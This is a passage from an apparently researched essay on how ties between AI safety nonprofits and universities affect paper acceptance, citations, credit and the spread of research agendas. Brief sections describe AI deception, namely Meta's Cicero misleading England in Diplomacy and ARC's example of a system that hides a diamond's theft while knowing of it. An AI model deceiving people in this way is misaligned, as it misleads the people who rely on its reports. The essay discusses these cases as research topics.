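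Knowing who wrote a paper does not necessarily change whether it is accepted. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated how posting a preprint before review affected acceptance at ICLR from 2018 to 2022. Better papers may be more likely to be posted early, so they used later citations to correct for quality. They concluded that early posting might slightly raise the chance of acceptance, but not significantly more for authors from high-ranking institutions.

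*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) gives some contrary evidence from ICLR 2020. Among papers with equal scores, a visible preprint helped those from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, but made no significant difference for those from the other top ten universities or from universities outside the top ten. The Go paper had MIT authors and a widely reported preprint, but ICLR rejected it.

### Two studies of borderline papers

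An area chair has the most freedom when the reviewers' scores put a paper near the acceptance threshold. Two studies have looked for favouritism in these decisions at ICLR and got opposite results.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, studied 5,313 borderline ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022. They ranked institutions by past success at ICLR and gave each paper the average rank of its authors' institutions. They then paired each of the 1,585 papers in the top 30% with a lower-ranked paper of similar scores, topic, length and year. ICLR accepted 51.2% of the higher-ranked papers and 53.7% of the others. Only the higher-ranked paper was accepted in 178 pairs, and only the lower-ranked one in 218. If anything, area chairs were harder on prestigious institutions, though the result was barely significant. A second set of pairs with a larger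 gap in rank gave a similar but less certain estimate.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025 by whether at least one author came from a university or other institution in the top 25 for computer science. At equal scores, the acceptance rate for papers without such an author was 0.5 percentage points lower in one part of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. The difference was 3.4 points for papers with a preprint that could reveal the authors, and 0.2 points for those without one. This would fit with some area chairs recognising the authors and giving prestigious ones the benefit of the doubt.

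The two results may differ because the researchers measured prestige differently. Adding one Berkeley professor to a team of eight would move a paper into the favoured group under the rule used by Ibrahim and colleagues, but might hardly change the average rank used by Chen and colleagues. The first rule is closer to what a nonprofit wants to know when it considers inviting a professor. The result also depends on the cutoff for the favoured group, since the gap almost disappeared when the 2026 study compared the top ten institutions with everyone else.

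Neither estimate is very secure. The gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found in the 2019–2025 data did not pass a stricter test that shuffled the prestige labels at random. They then applied their method to ICLR 2026, which they had not examined when they planned the study. The gap there was 2.8 points and passed the stricter test, which is fairly good evidence that the gap exists, at least in that year.

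The cause could still be something other than prestige. Area chairs read the papers and the authors' replies, and may notice merits that the scores miss. Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If so, the accepted papers from those authors should have done better later than the other accepted papers. Instead they received somewhat fewer citations. This doesn't rule out unfairness, because famous institutions attract citations for reasons besides quality, but the study found no sign of a higher standard on any of its five measures.

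Even taken at face value, the gap is small. About 38% of the study's reviewed papers were borderline. If a top university's name raises the acceptance rate of those papers by 3.4 points when they have a preprint, and has no effect on the rest, it raises the overall acceptance rate by about 1.3 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not treat nonprofits separately. They compared top institutions with everyone else, including most of the world's universities.

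### Skill in writing for reviewers

An experienced co-author can choose convincing comparisons, anticipate objections and answer reviewers well, and reviewers can see all of this even when the names are hidden. Skill should therefore raise reviewers' scores whether or not a preprint reveals the names, while the benefit of a name should be largest when reviewers or area chairs know who wrote the paper.

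Some evidence suggests that authors' skill matters, though it is less rigorous than the experiments on names. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* reports that 80% of accepted papers had an experienced author, compared with 60% of rejected ones. At a conference that accepted 30% of submissions, this would mean accepting about 36% of papers with an experienced author and 18% of those without. At ICLR 2026, the acceptance rates of papers with and without an author on the conference's roster of reviewers were in a similar ratio.

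Part of this difference may come from experienced researchers choosing better problems and doing better experiments, not just from better writing. A nonprofit can also get this advantage without a university by hiring experienced authors. Nonprofits whose staff have never published at a conference probably have the most to gain from writing with a professor.

The earlier cases mostly fit skill better than names, although none of them can separate the two cleanly:

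- MIRI's best-received paper in the 2016 review had a co-author who already worked in its subfield, although the reviewer may also have known the name.
- David Krueger helped to write the goal misgeneralization paper, which went through double-blind review.
- Redwood's NeurIPS paper on adversarial training did not need a professor's name.
- The Go paper's two professors had both names and experience to offer, and neither was enough at ICLR.
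- Evans kept publishing after moving to Truthful AI, as one would expect if the skill belonged to the person, but he also kept a Berkeley affiliation.

An experiment could measure the effect of skill directly. A funder could pay professors to help nonprofits with their drafts and, if more teams applied than the professors had time for, use a lottery to decide which teams got help. The professors would stay off the author lists until after the acceptance decisions, with the teams' agreement and the conference's permission, so their names could not influence the outcome. Comparing all the teams that won the lottery with all those that lost would remove the selection effect, because the professors would not have chosen the drafts.

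Conferences can still run experiments during real peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomized trial at ICML 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. A lottery for nonprofits would be much smaller, but it would need about 330 drafts in each group to detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 35%, so it would probably have to run for several years.

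## Citations, and which institution gets the credit

Citations are easier to study than acceptance rates in one respect, because researchers can cite a preprint even if a conference rejects it, so rejected papers can still be counted. But nobody appears to have compared citations of nonprofits' joint papers with citations of their other papers either. The closest substitutes are a database of safety research from 2020 and a much broader ranking of institutions, both compiled for other purposes.

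### The 2020 database of safety research

Two people compiled the database as a side project, partly to help donors judge organizations by their research. Their analysis covered about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 organizations with an interest in AI safety produced between 2016 and 2020. The 17 included nonprofits such as MIRI and Ought, university groups such as CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. They left out blog and forum posts, which made up a good part of some nonprofits' work.

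A collaboration matrix in the analysis gives, for each pair of organizations, the share of one's papers that also involved the other. It also gives the share of each organization's papers that involved none of the other 16. A paper by MIRI and a Stanford professor would fall into this last group, because Stanford is not one of the 17. The matrix therefore shows how much safety organizations worked with one another, but gives little information about how much nonprofits worked with universities.

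The compilers linked a paper to an organization if an author listed the organization as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. This method counts some help that author lists don't show, but not all of BERI's, since researchers don't have to acknowledge it.

The compilers then divided each paper, and its citations, equally among the organizations linked to it. If four researchers at MIRI and one at CHAI write a paper that gets 60 citations, each organization receives 30. If the fifth author works at Stanford instead, MIRI apparently receives all 60, because Stanford is not on the list. The compilers acknowledged that organizations rarely contribute equally to a paper, but they had no quick way to divide the credit more accurately.

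The compilers also called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive", since citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those relevant to self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a list of the most cited. Dates are also a problem, because the compilers used each published paper's publication date even if it had been collecting citations as a preprint for years, as "Cheating Death in Damascus" had. The number of technical papers from the 17 organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and the compilers could not explain why. They advised against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

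A machine learning researcher objected that the list of most-cited papers included AugMix, whose first author was Dan Hendrycks, but left out another paper Hendrycks had published the same year. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019. The researcher said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that the missing paper was a borderline case, because someone would probably have written it even without any concern about advanced AI. The compiler added it but expected to drop it again the next year.

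An affiliation could thus determine whether a paper entered the database. This matters when using such data to measure the effect of co-authors, because a co-author from a listed organization can raise a researcher's recorded citations even if no more people cite the work.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University, covers far more papers. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

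ETO defines AI safety very broadly. Its colleagues labelled a set of articles by hand, and ETO trained a classifier to imitate their judgements, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*. The main clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which alignment nonprofits seldom work on. The higher citation average is therefore not evidence about the nonprofits.

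These organizations are in the top ten of ETO's ranking for 2019–2024. An article counts as top-cited if it is among the most cited 10% of safety articles from its year.

| Organization | Articles | Citations per article | Top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
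| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 119 |
| Georgia Tech | 358 | 53.0 | Fewer than 74 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | Fewer than 74 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 |

The ranking mainly reflects the size of the institutions, and no alignment nonprofit is large enough to appear in it. The tenth-place institution published 326 articles in six years, far more than an organization the size of FAR.AI could write.

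ETO counts an article once for every organization that at least one author listed, so Jacob Steinhardt's affiliation alone makes the GPT-2 circuit paper a full Berkeley article. According to ETO's *Documentation*, each article stays with the institution that the author belonged to at the time. If a professor moves from Georgetown to Oxford, the old papers still count for Georgetown. Articles with no recorded affiliation may drop out of the ranking.

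Average citation counts depend heavily on a few highly cited articles. Berkeley's 87 top-cited articles averaged 295 citations each, about three quarters of all citations to its 412 articles. A small organization's average would be even less stable. If a nonprofit had 20 articles with 50 citations each and published one more that got 5,000, its average would rise from 50 to 286. If that article had a professor as a coauthor, joint papers would appear to be cited far more than the rest.

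The ranking also gives a little evidence about companies. Google's average is more than twice that of any university in the table, and Microsoft's is somewhat higher than Carnegie Mellon's. But the other eight companies in ETO's top ten, which include Meta, Amazon and IBM, average between 45 and 78, much like the universities. So working with a company does not seem to increase citations in general. ETO does not separate articles Google's researchers wrote alone from those they wrote with academics, and academics may have saved their most promising projects for a partner with so much computing power.

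### Whether papers from several institutions get more citations

Better evidence comes from studies of science as a whole. In *Multi-University Research Teams*, Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008) examined 4.2 million papers from 662 American universities. For 1995 to 2005, they compared papers by authors at two universities with papers by several authors at the same one, and measured how often each kind received more citations than the average for its field and year. They adjusted for subfield, year and the number of authors.

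In science and engineering, 32.7% of single-university papers had above-average citations. Papers from two universities were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have them. In the social sciences, the difference was 5.8 points.

The benefit depended on the partners' standing. Jones and colleagues ranked universities by the total citations to papers written entirely within them. In science and engineering, 37.2% of papers from a single top-5% university received above-average citations, and the chance was 6.2 percentage points higher when two such universities worked together. When both partners came from the bottom 80%, the chance was slightly lower than for papers from a single university in that group.

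Pairings of a stronger and a weaker university are the closest analogue to a small nonprofit working with Berkeley. Their joint papers' citation results fell between those of the two universities' own papers, usually nearer to the stronger one's. A single-university paper from the bottom group had a 23.5% chance of above-average citations. With a partner from the top group, the chance would typically be above 30%.

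Some of the apparent benefit to the weaker partner is probably a selection effect. Researchers at top universities worked with one another 14% more often than chance would predict, and with the bottom group 19% less often. A Stanford professor who writes with someone at an obscure university may have picked an unusually able person or an unusually good project, so the paper might have been widely cited anyway. Jones and colleagues left open whether such matching by status or quality explains their results. They also studied only universities, so their ranking doesn't include nonprofits, some of which may be closer to the top group than to the bottom one.

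Even if the same effects applied to alignment research, the field would be too small for anyone to detect them. Under the formula used above for acceptance rates, detecting a rise from 32.7% to 35.6% would require about 4,200 papers in each group, and detecting the larger gain for two top universities would require nearly 1,000. The analysis of the 2020 database included 360 papers in total.

A university's prestige might also help an idea spread. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied how research topics spread between the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They looked for the first person in each department to publish on a topic and checked whether that person had brought the topic along when hired. They did not measure citations. Across five topics,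 88 of 241 adoptions came through hiring, and in 81% of those the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

Morgan and colleagues then simulated the spread of imaginary ideas. Each department that adopted an idea had one chance to pass it to each department that had hired its graduates, and the probability of success represented the idea's quality. Very good ideas spread widely wherever they started, but mediocre ones spread much further if they started at a prestigious university, mainly because 18 of the 205 departments had trained half of all the faculty.

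The simulation assumes that an idea's quality is unrelated to where it comes from. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that if prestigious universities produce better ideas, quality would be mixed up with the effect they describe. The evidence from real hiring is also weakest for deep learning, where alignment research is concentrated. Of the departments that took up deep learning, 35% did so by hiring someone, compared with 34% expected by chance.

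A nonprofit that awards no doctorates would have no outgoing connections in this network, so its ideas would have to reach universities through papers, meetings or the students who work with it. A doctoral student on a joint paper might do more to spread an idea than a famous professor would, but only if the student goes on to a faculty job. The benefit might take ten years to appear.

### Who connects the field

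*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science students at Columbia, studies co-authorship instead of citations. The students considered using both, but found it hard to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. They also thought a citation was more ambiguous than a shared byline, since a researcher may cite a paper to praise it or to attack it.

Their 200 papers, from 2015 to 2025, had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. About 95% of both the authors and the institutions belonged to a single connected network. Institutions, whether nonprofits, companies or universities, were only slightly more likely to work with their own kind than with another.

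The students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution more credit for a joint paper if its partner also has a high score. Elite universities ranked highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers, but ranked much lower because more of their work was internal.

A university ranks high on this measure when it has many well-connected partners, whether or not it did most of the work. The students made the link between two institutions stronger when a paper had more authors from each, using the formula ln(1 + *ab*) for *a* authors from one and *b* from the other. Five authors from each give a link of 3.3, while nine nonprofit researchers and one professor give 2.3, about 70% as strong. One professor who adds their name to many nonprofits' papers could therefore raise a university's rank considerably.

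For individuals, the students used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. If Ann and Carol have never written together but have both written with Bob, then Bob connects them. Authors with several affiliations made up less than 10% of the total but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile on this measure. Most had changed institutions in mid-career, rather than as students taking a first job at a company or nonprofit.

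Part of this result may be automatic. A quarter of 1,815 authors would be about 450 people, and 60% of those would be 270, but fewer than 182 authors had several affiliations. Both figures can be right only if many authors tie at the cutoff, leaving far fewer than 450 above it. Such a tie is likely because someone with only one paper in the collection normally has a betweenness of zero, since that paper already links all their co-authors directly. The students defined multiple affiliations as affiliations "across papers", so someone with one paper would probably not qualify there either. Writing several papers therefore makes an author more likely both to have a high betweenness and to appear under several institutions.

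The students say the pattern holds at any cutoff, but the problem remains because a higher cutoff also selects people with many papers. Comparing authors who have more than one affiliation with others who had written as many papers would show whether moving between institutions matters in itself. It may well matter, since Owain Evans and Adam Gleave have both plainly connected people at Berkeley with people at nonprofits.

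Readers objected mainly to how the students had chosen the 200 papers. The students began with landmark papers, added more from X, two alignment forums and searches for prominent researchers, and checked the result against four reading lists, including one compiled by CHAI and one by a Harvard professor. One commenter pointed out that the collection represents what a few people regard as the canon. About 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is in the collection, and the relevant ones alone would make a very different sample. Other commenters wanted many more papers from fellowship programs such as MATS.

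The students replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and that keywords might give a distorted picture of such a fragmented field. This is a fair defence of choosing papers by hand, but it doesn't justify the ranking of institutions, because people who look for papers by prominent researchers will tend to find prominent universities. The students plan to repeat the analysis with a larger and less selective collection.

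They interpret the field as a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining independent. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026 that seems to come from the same project, makes a similar argument. This interpretation fits cases such as CAIS's free computing for professors. But a co-authorship network records only who wrote papers together, so it cannot show what each side gave or got.

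### Five ways to credit the same paper

Suppose four researchers at a nonprofit and one professor write a paper, and each lists one affiliation. Who gets the credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | Nonprofit's credit | University's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting, as in ETO's ranking | 1 | 1 |
| Equal division between institutions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Division by author | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A ranking that lists only professors | 0 | 0.2 |
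| The 2020 database, if the university is not on its list | 1 | 0 |

If a joint paper by a nonprofit and a university gets 100 citations, the university's share could be anything from none to all 100, depending on the counting method. Full counting double-counts the citations, because each institution would report all 100, for a combined total of 200.

CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments, gives nonprofits no credit for joint papers. It includes only full-time, tenure-track professors who can supervise computer science doctorates on their own. According to its *FAQ*, each professor gets 1/*N* of the credit for a paper with *N* authors, whoever the other authors are. If one professor writes a paper with four nonprofit researchers, the professor's university gets 0.2 of the credit and no institution gets the other 0.8. CSRankings counts papers at selective conferences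 and ignores citations, on the ground that academics can manipulate them.

The rule gives odd results for some papers. For the Go paper, Berkeley would get two elevenths of the credit, or 0.18, for its two professors' general feedback. MIT would get nothing for the first author, Tony Wang, because he was a doctoral student, and FAR.AI would also get nothing. For the GPT-2 circuit paper, Berkeley would get 0.2, twice its share under fractional counting, because CSRankings does not split a professor's credit with a second employer such as Redwood.

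A university can also gain credit after a paper is published. According to CSRankings, a paper counts in full if all its authors are professors or "end up becoming" professors. If a nonprofit researcher took a faculty job in 2030, the new university could apparently gain credit for an earlier paper it had no part in. ETO would still credit that paper to the nonprofit.

CSRankings divides credit among all authors because dividing it only among professors would reward them for working with people outside the ranking, such as company researchers, instead of with other academics. But under its rule, a department loses credit when its professors add coauthors from outside the ranking. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) criticizes the rule because a professor who adds a second student to a two-person paper cuts the department's credit from a half to a third. By the same logic, a professor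 who writes a paper with four nonprofit researchers earns the department a fifth of the credit, compared with half for a paper with one student.

Few professors are likely to turn down an interesting project for this reason, since their careers depend more on how good and how well known their papers are. A nonprofit has even less reason to care about a ranking meant for prospective doctoral students. But the example shows how a university can appear to dominate a subject in a table that lists only universities.

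People who work at two places need a further rule. RePEc, a database of economics research, lets authors state how much of their work belongs to each affiliation and divides their scores accordingly. Under a similar rule, Evans could state how much of his time goes to Truthful AI and how much, if any, to Berkeley. That would probably be more accurate than an equal split, though authors might overstate the share of an employer they needed to please.

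### A paper that the press gave to MIT

Newspapers have no formal rule for dividing credit, and their readers see only who gets it. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) surveys cases in which AI systems misled people. The best known involves Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England and promised England protection. The paper also covers proposed laws, including one that would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine.

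The survey had five authors. Peter Park was at MIT. Simon Goldstein, who contributed equally with Park, listed both the Australian Catholic University and CAIS. Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks listed only CAIS. Fractional counting gives CAIS 70% of the credit, MIT 20% and the Australian university 10%.

The journal *Patterns* published the survey on 10 May 2024, and the press divided the credit very differently. All five of these news reports named MIT, and none named CAIS:

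- Williams (2024), in *AI systems are getting better at tricking us*, wrote for *MIT Technology Review*, which belongs to MIT. The article introduces Park as a postdoctoral fellow there and calls the others "the researchers".
- AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) refers to "Park and colleagues".
- Aron, in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?*, came closest to mentioning CAIS, describing Park's co-authors as "three from San Francisco, one from Australia".
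- Live Science's *'Master of deception'* gives Park's post at MIT and mentions "his colleagues".
- ScienceAlert's *AI has already become a master of lies and deception, scientists warn* describes Park as an MIT mathematician and cognitive scientist.

Other coverage also tended to give MIT the credit. Krishnamurthy's *AI has learned how to deceive and manipulate humans* (2024) described a study "led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The *Guardian* called it "an analysis by MIT researchers", and MIT News repeated the phrase on the university's website. One exception was the In-Sights blog post *Racing toward danger* (2024), which credited both Park of MIT and "academics associated with the Center for AI Safety".

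Five reports are a small sample, and they are not independent. Several contain identical quotations from Park, and Live Science attributes one to a prepared statement, so the reporters probably worked from the same press material. Counting reprints, such as what appears to be AFP's story in the Taipei Times (2024), would make the sample bigger without adding information. Still, the result is much more lopsided than the coverage of the Go paper.

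The simplest explanation is that reporters name the employer of whoever they quote, and they mostly quoted Park. The exception, the Australian technology magazine *Information Age*, supports this because it interviewed Goldstein, who worked in Australia. MIT may also have been easier to name because it needs no explanation, while "the Center for AI Safety" might have needed another sentence. Park and O'Gara (2023), summarizing the 2023 preprint in *AI Deception*, described Park as both an MIT fellow and the director of an organization called StakeOut.AI, but none of the five reports mentioned StakeOut.AI.

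If CAIS wanted people to worry about deceptive AI and consider new laws, the coverage served it well, and CAIS didn't need to be famous for that. AFP, Aron and ScienceAlert all reported some of the survey's policy proposals, and readers may have trusted the proposals more because they seemed to come from MIT. CAIS also gives professors computing power for papers published under their universities' names, so it evidently doesn't insist on getting the credit.

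A nonprofit does need recognition for other purposes, such as attracting donors and staff. Donors who follow the field could find CAIS on the title page, but a student who read only the *Guardian* would have thought MIT was the place to study deceptive AI. There is no public sign that CAIS chose to avoid attention, and it might have received more if Hendrycks or O'Gara had spoken to reporters.

Readers who were told only that the survey came from "MIT researchers" also didn't learn that four of the five authors had ties to an organization that exists to reduce the dangers of AI. They might reasonably want to know that when deciding how much to trust a warning about AI. The ties don't make the survey wrong, and readers can check its examples against the original research.

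## Which nonprofit agendas academics took up

Even a nonprofit that cares little about credit may care a lot whether other researchers take up its agenda. Academics now publish hundreds of papers on interpretability but few on MIRI's old subject, agent foundations. Both agendas had university ties, so those ties don't obviously explain the difference.

### What the main conferences accept

A 2026 dataset covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 on, except those at NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999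 in 2026 (8.3%).

The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics, including these:

| Topic | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a trained model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people want | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their faults | 286 |
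| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of ideal reasoners | 27 |
| AI control | Safeguards against models that try to get around them | 9 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers give a flaw on purpose, to study it | 5 |

The small counts are unreliable because each paper gets only one topic. A paper on AI control that tests a way of monitoring a model could easily be counted among the 53 papers on monitoring. The low count of nine control papers is therefore weak evidence that academics ignored Redwood's main agenda.

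The dataset's count of 27 papers probably understates academic interest in agent foundations, though interpretability has 24 times as many. MIRI's joint papers appeared at a theorem-proving conference, at UAI and in a philosophy journal, none of which the dataset covers. The dataset also leaves out workshops, preprints and forum posts.

The interpretability figure may be too high as a measure of what nonprofits achieved. Academics were trying to explain neural networks' decisions long before Redwood existed, and the compilers admit that the line between safety and explainability is fuzzy.

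### Papers with and without a tie to a safety organization

The compilers also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They then used a language model to classify each paper by the organization that led it. By this classification, MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, the Montreal institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every paper with at least one author from the organization puts the companies ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

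The two counts differ mainly because of their counting rules. A company counts as leading a paper only if its own researchers led it, so a paper by one DeepMind employee and several professors adds to DeepMind's second total but not its first. MATS can count as leading a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The compilers also admit that they were more generous to Mila than to the companies.

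Open Philanthropy is the funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a tie to an organization or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the compilers could retrieve in full (16%) had one. The share fell because the number of papers without a visible tie grew from 4 to 804, while the number with one grew thirtyfold.

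This suggests that most of the growth came from people outside the organizations that started the field. The search missed roughly a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only a percentage point or two. A bigger problem is that the list includes companies and funders, so these figures do not measure ties between nonprofits and universities. They also leave out anyone who learned the subject at a nonprofit and then wrote a paper at a university, unless the paper mentioned the nonprofit.

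### Two agendas with university ties

University ties do not seem to have decided which agendas spread. MIRI had co-authors on agent foundations at Cambridge, Oxford and the Australian National University years before Redwood and Berkeley published their account of a circuit in GPT-2, but few other academics took up the subject. MIRI's turn to private research may be partly responsible, since outsiders cannot build on results they have not seen.

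Academics took up interpretability, and nonprofits working on it had ties to universities, but those ties came too late to have started the trend. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published their influential "Circuits" articles from March 2020, before Redwood existed. Preprints on this kind of interpretability doubled from 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, by a rough keyword count, before the Redwood and Berkeley paper on GPT-2 came out. Redwood and Berkeley may have sped up the growth by giving academics a concrete example to copy, but the agenda came from a company at least as much as from any nonprofit.

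### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, posed a problem that Berkeley researchers took up without writing a joint paper with ARC. The problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to get an AI system to report what it knows. ARC's report gives the example of a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system might know this, yet predict only that the camera will show the diamond.

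Ordinary training may not produce an honest system. People can reward correct answers only in cases they can check, and in those cases an honest system gives the same answers as one that says whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when that person is wrong, which is when honesty matters most.

Collin Burns and three colleagues turned this into an experiment in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which appeared at ICLR in 2023. They took yes-or-no questions and gave a language model two versions of each, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then trained a simple probe, which turns the model's internal activity into a probability that the statement is true. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, the probe tries to minimize

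$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every answer. Training uses no labels for which answers are correct, so the probe does not learn to copy human judgements.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues had made part of ARC's problem testable, but they had not solved it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later showed that many features besides truth satisfy the two conditions. When they added a character's opinion to the text, for instance, the probe could pick up the opinion instead.

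Three of the four authors listed Berkeley as their affiliation, the fourth listed Peking University, and none listed ARC. This agenda therefore reached a university without a joint paper. But one of the Berkeley authors, Jacob Steinhardt, had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Christiano and others in 2016. Academics who had never met anyone at ARC might have been slower to take an interest.

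### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, and a nonprofit brought his agenda to other researchers. The theory concerns models whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can change in many ways without altering what the model does. Neural networks are such models, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a network's complexity.

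Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a better measure. Take all the parameter settings near a trained network whose loss, or error, is within a small amount *ε* of the network's own. As *ε* shrinks, the volume *V* of this set usually shrinks according to

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. For a model with two parameters and the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², *λ* is 1, so dividing *ε* by 16 also divides the area by 16. For the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, *λ* is 1/4, so the same change only halves the area. The second model's parameters have more freedom, so it counts as simpler. In an ordinary statistical model *λ* is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

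Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues nudge the parameters at random around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average. The method was accurate on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters for which theorists already knew the answer.

Timaeus announced itself in October 2023 as a safety organization devoted to this theory, with a $142,000 grant. It credited its agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. It planned to bring established scientists into alignment, and organized or planned meetings in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford that year. One of its founders, Jesse Hoogland, had been a MATS fellow and an assistant in David Krueger's lab.

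Timaeus wrote most of its early papers jointly with university researchers. On the learning coefficient paper, two authors listed Timaeus, two listed Melbourne and one listed Monash University. Another paper, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), measured the complexity of individual attention heads as a small language model learned. The heads began alike and then diverged. Those that ended up simplest did tasks such as matching brackets, while the more complex ones memorized common phrases. ICLR selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025. By then Timaeus had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year.

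Researchers elsewhere have started to use these ideas. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) has no co-author from Timaeus or Melbourne. The three researchers, all at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied how an open model with a billion parameters learned to match brackets. They disabled parts of the model to find which of its 144 components were responsible. They then checked, at 154 stages of training, whether the geometry of the loss could be used to identify the same components.

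The two approaches agreed in part. When a component became more important to the task, the loss usually began to rise more steeply around its parameters, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, and the measure of steepness is older than Timaeus's work. Ji and colleagues also criticized the standard way of estimating the coefficient in large models, because it either moved the parameters so far that the model's predictions changed or held them so tightly that the result reflected little except the researchers' starting assumptions. In early 2025, Timaeus had said that its work on models with billions of parameters had removed its main doubts that the method was practical.

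This criticism is a better sign of academic acceptance than a passing citation, because Ji and colleagues had to understand the method well enough to test it. Mathematicians have shown some interest too. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites the work on attention heads as a reason to study the coefficient. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that people working on singular learning theory share its goal but use different tools. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points out a large gap between the theory's idealized form of learning, which weighs all possible parameters, and ordinary training. It is still unclear whether the theory predicts what that training will find.

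This is respectable progress for an agenda with few people behind it, but it is far less popular than interpretability in general. Some of the activity still depends on the founders. For example, Murfet was one of three organizers of a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney in November 2025.

By then Murfet had left academia. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he became Timaeus's director of research in early 2025. In 2026 he and other leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. The founders included Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the goal misgeneralization paper. They wanted theorists and engineers in one organization because they feared that separate groups would exchange ideas too slowly. Although a university tie had helped launch the agenda, Murfet, its leading academic,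 concluded that a nonprofit was a better place to pursue it.

### Fit, open models and cost

| Agenda | Early university tie | Academic uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Papers by Redwood and Berkeley | Very large |
| Agent foundations | Papers with Cambridge, Oxford and others | Small |
| Singular learning theory | Melbourne mathematician set the agenda | Small but growing |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | No joint paper | Berkeley took it up within about a year |

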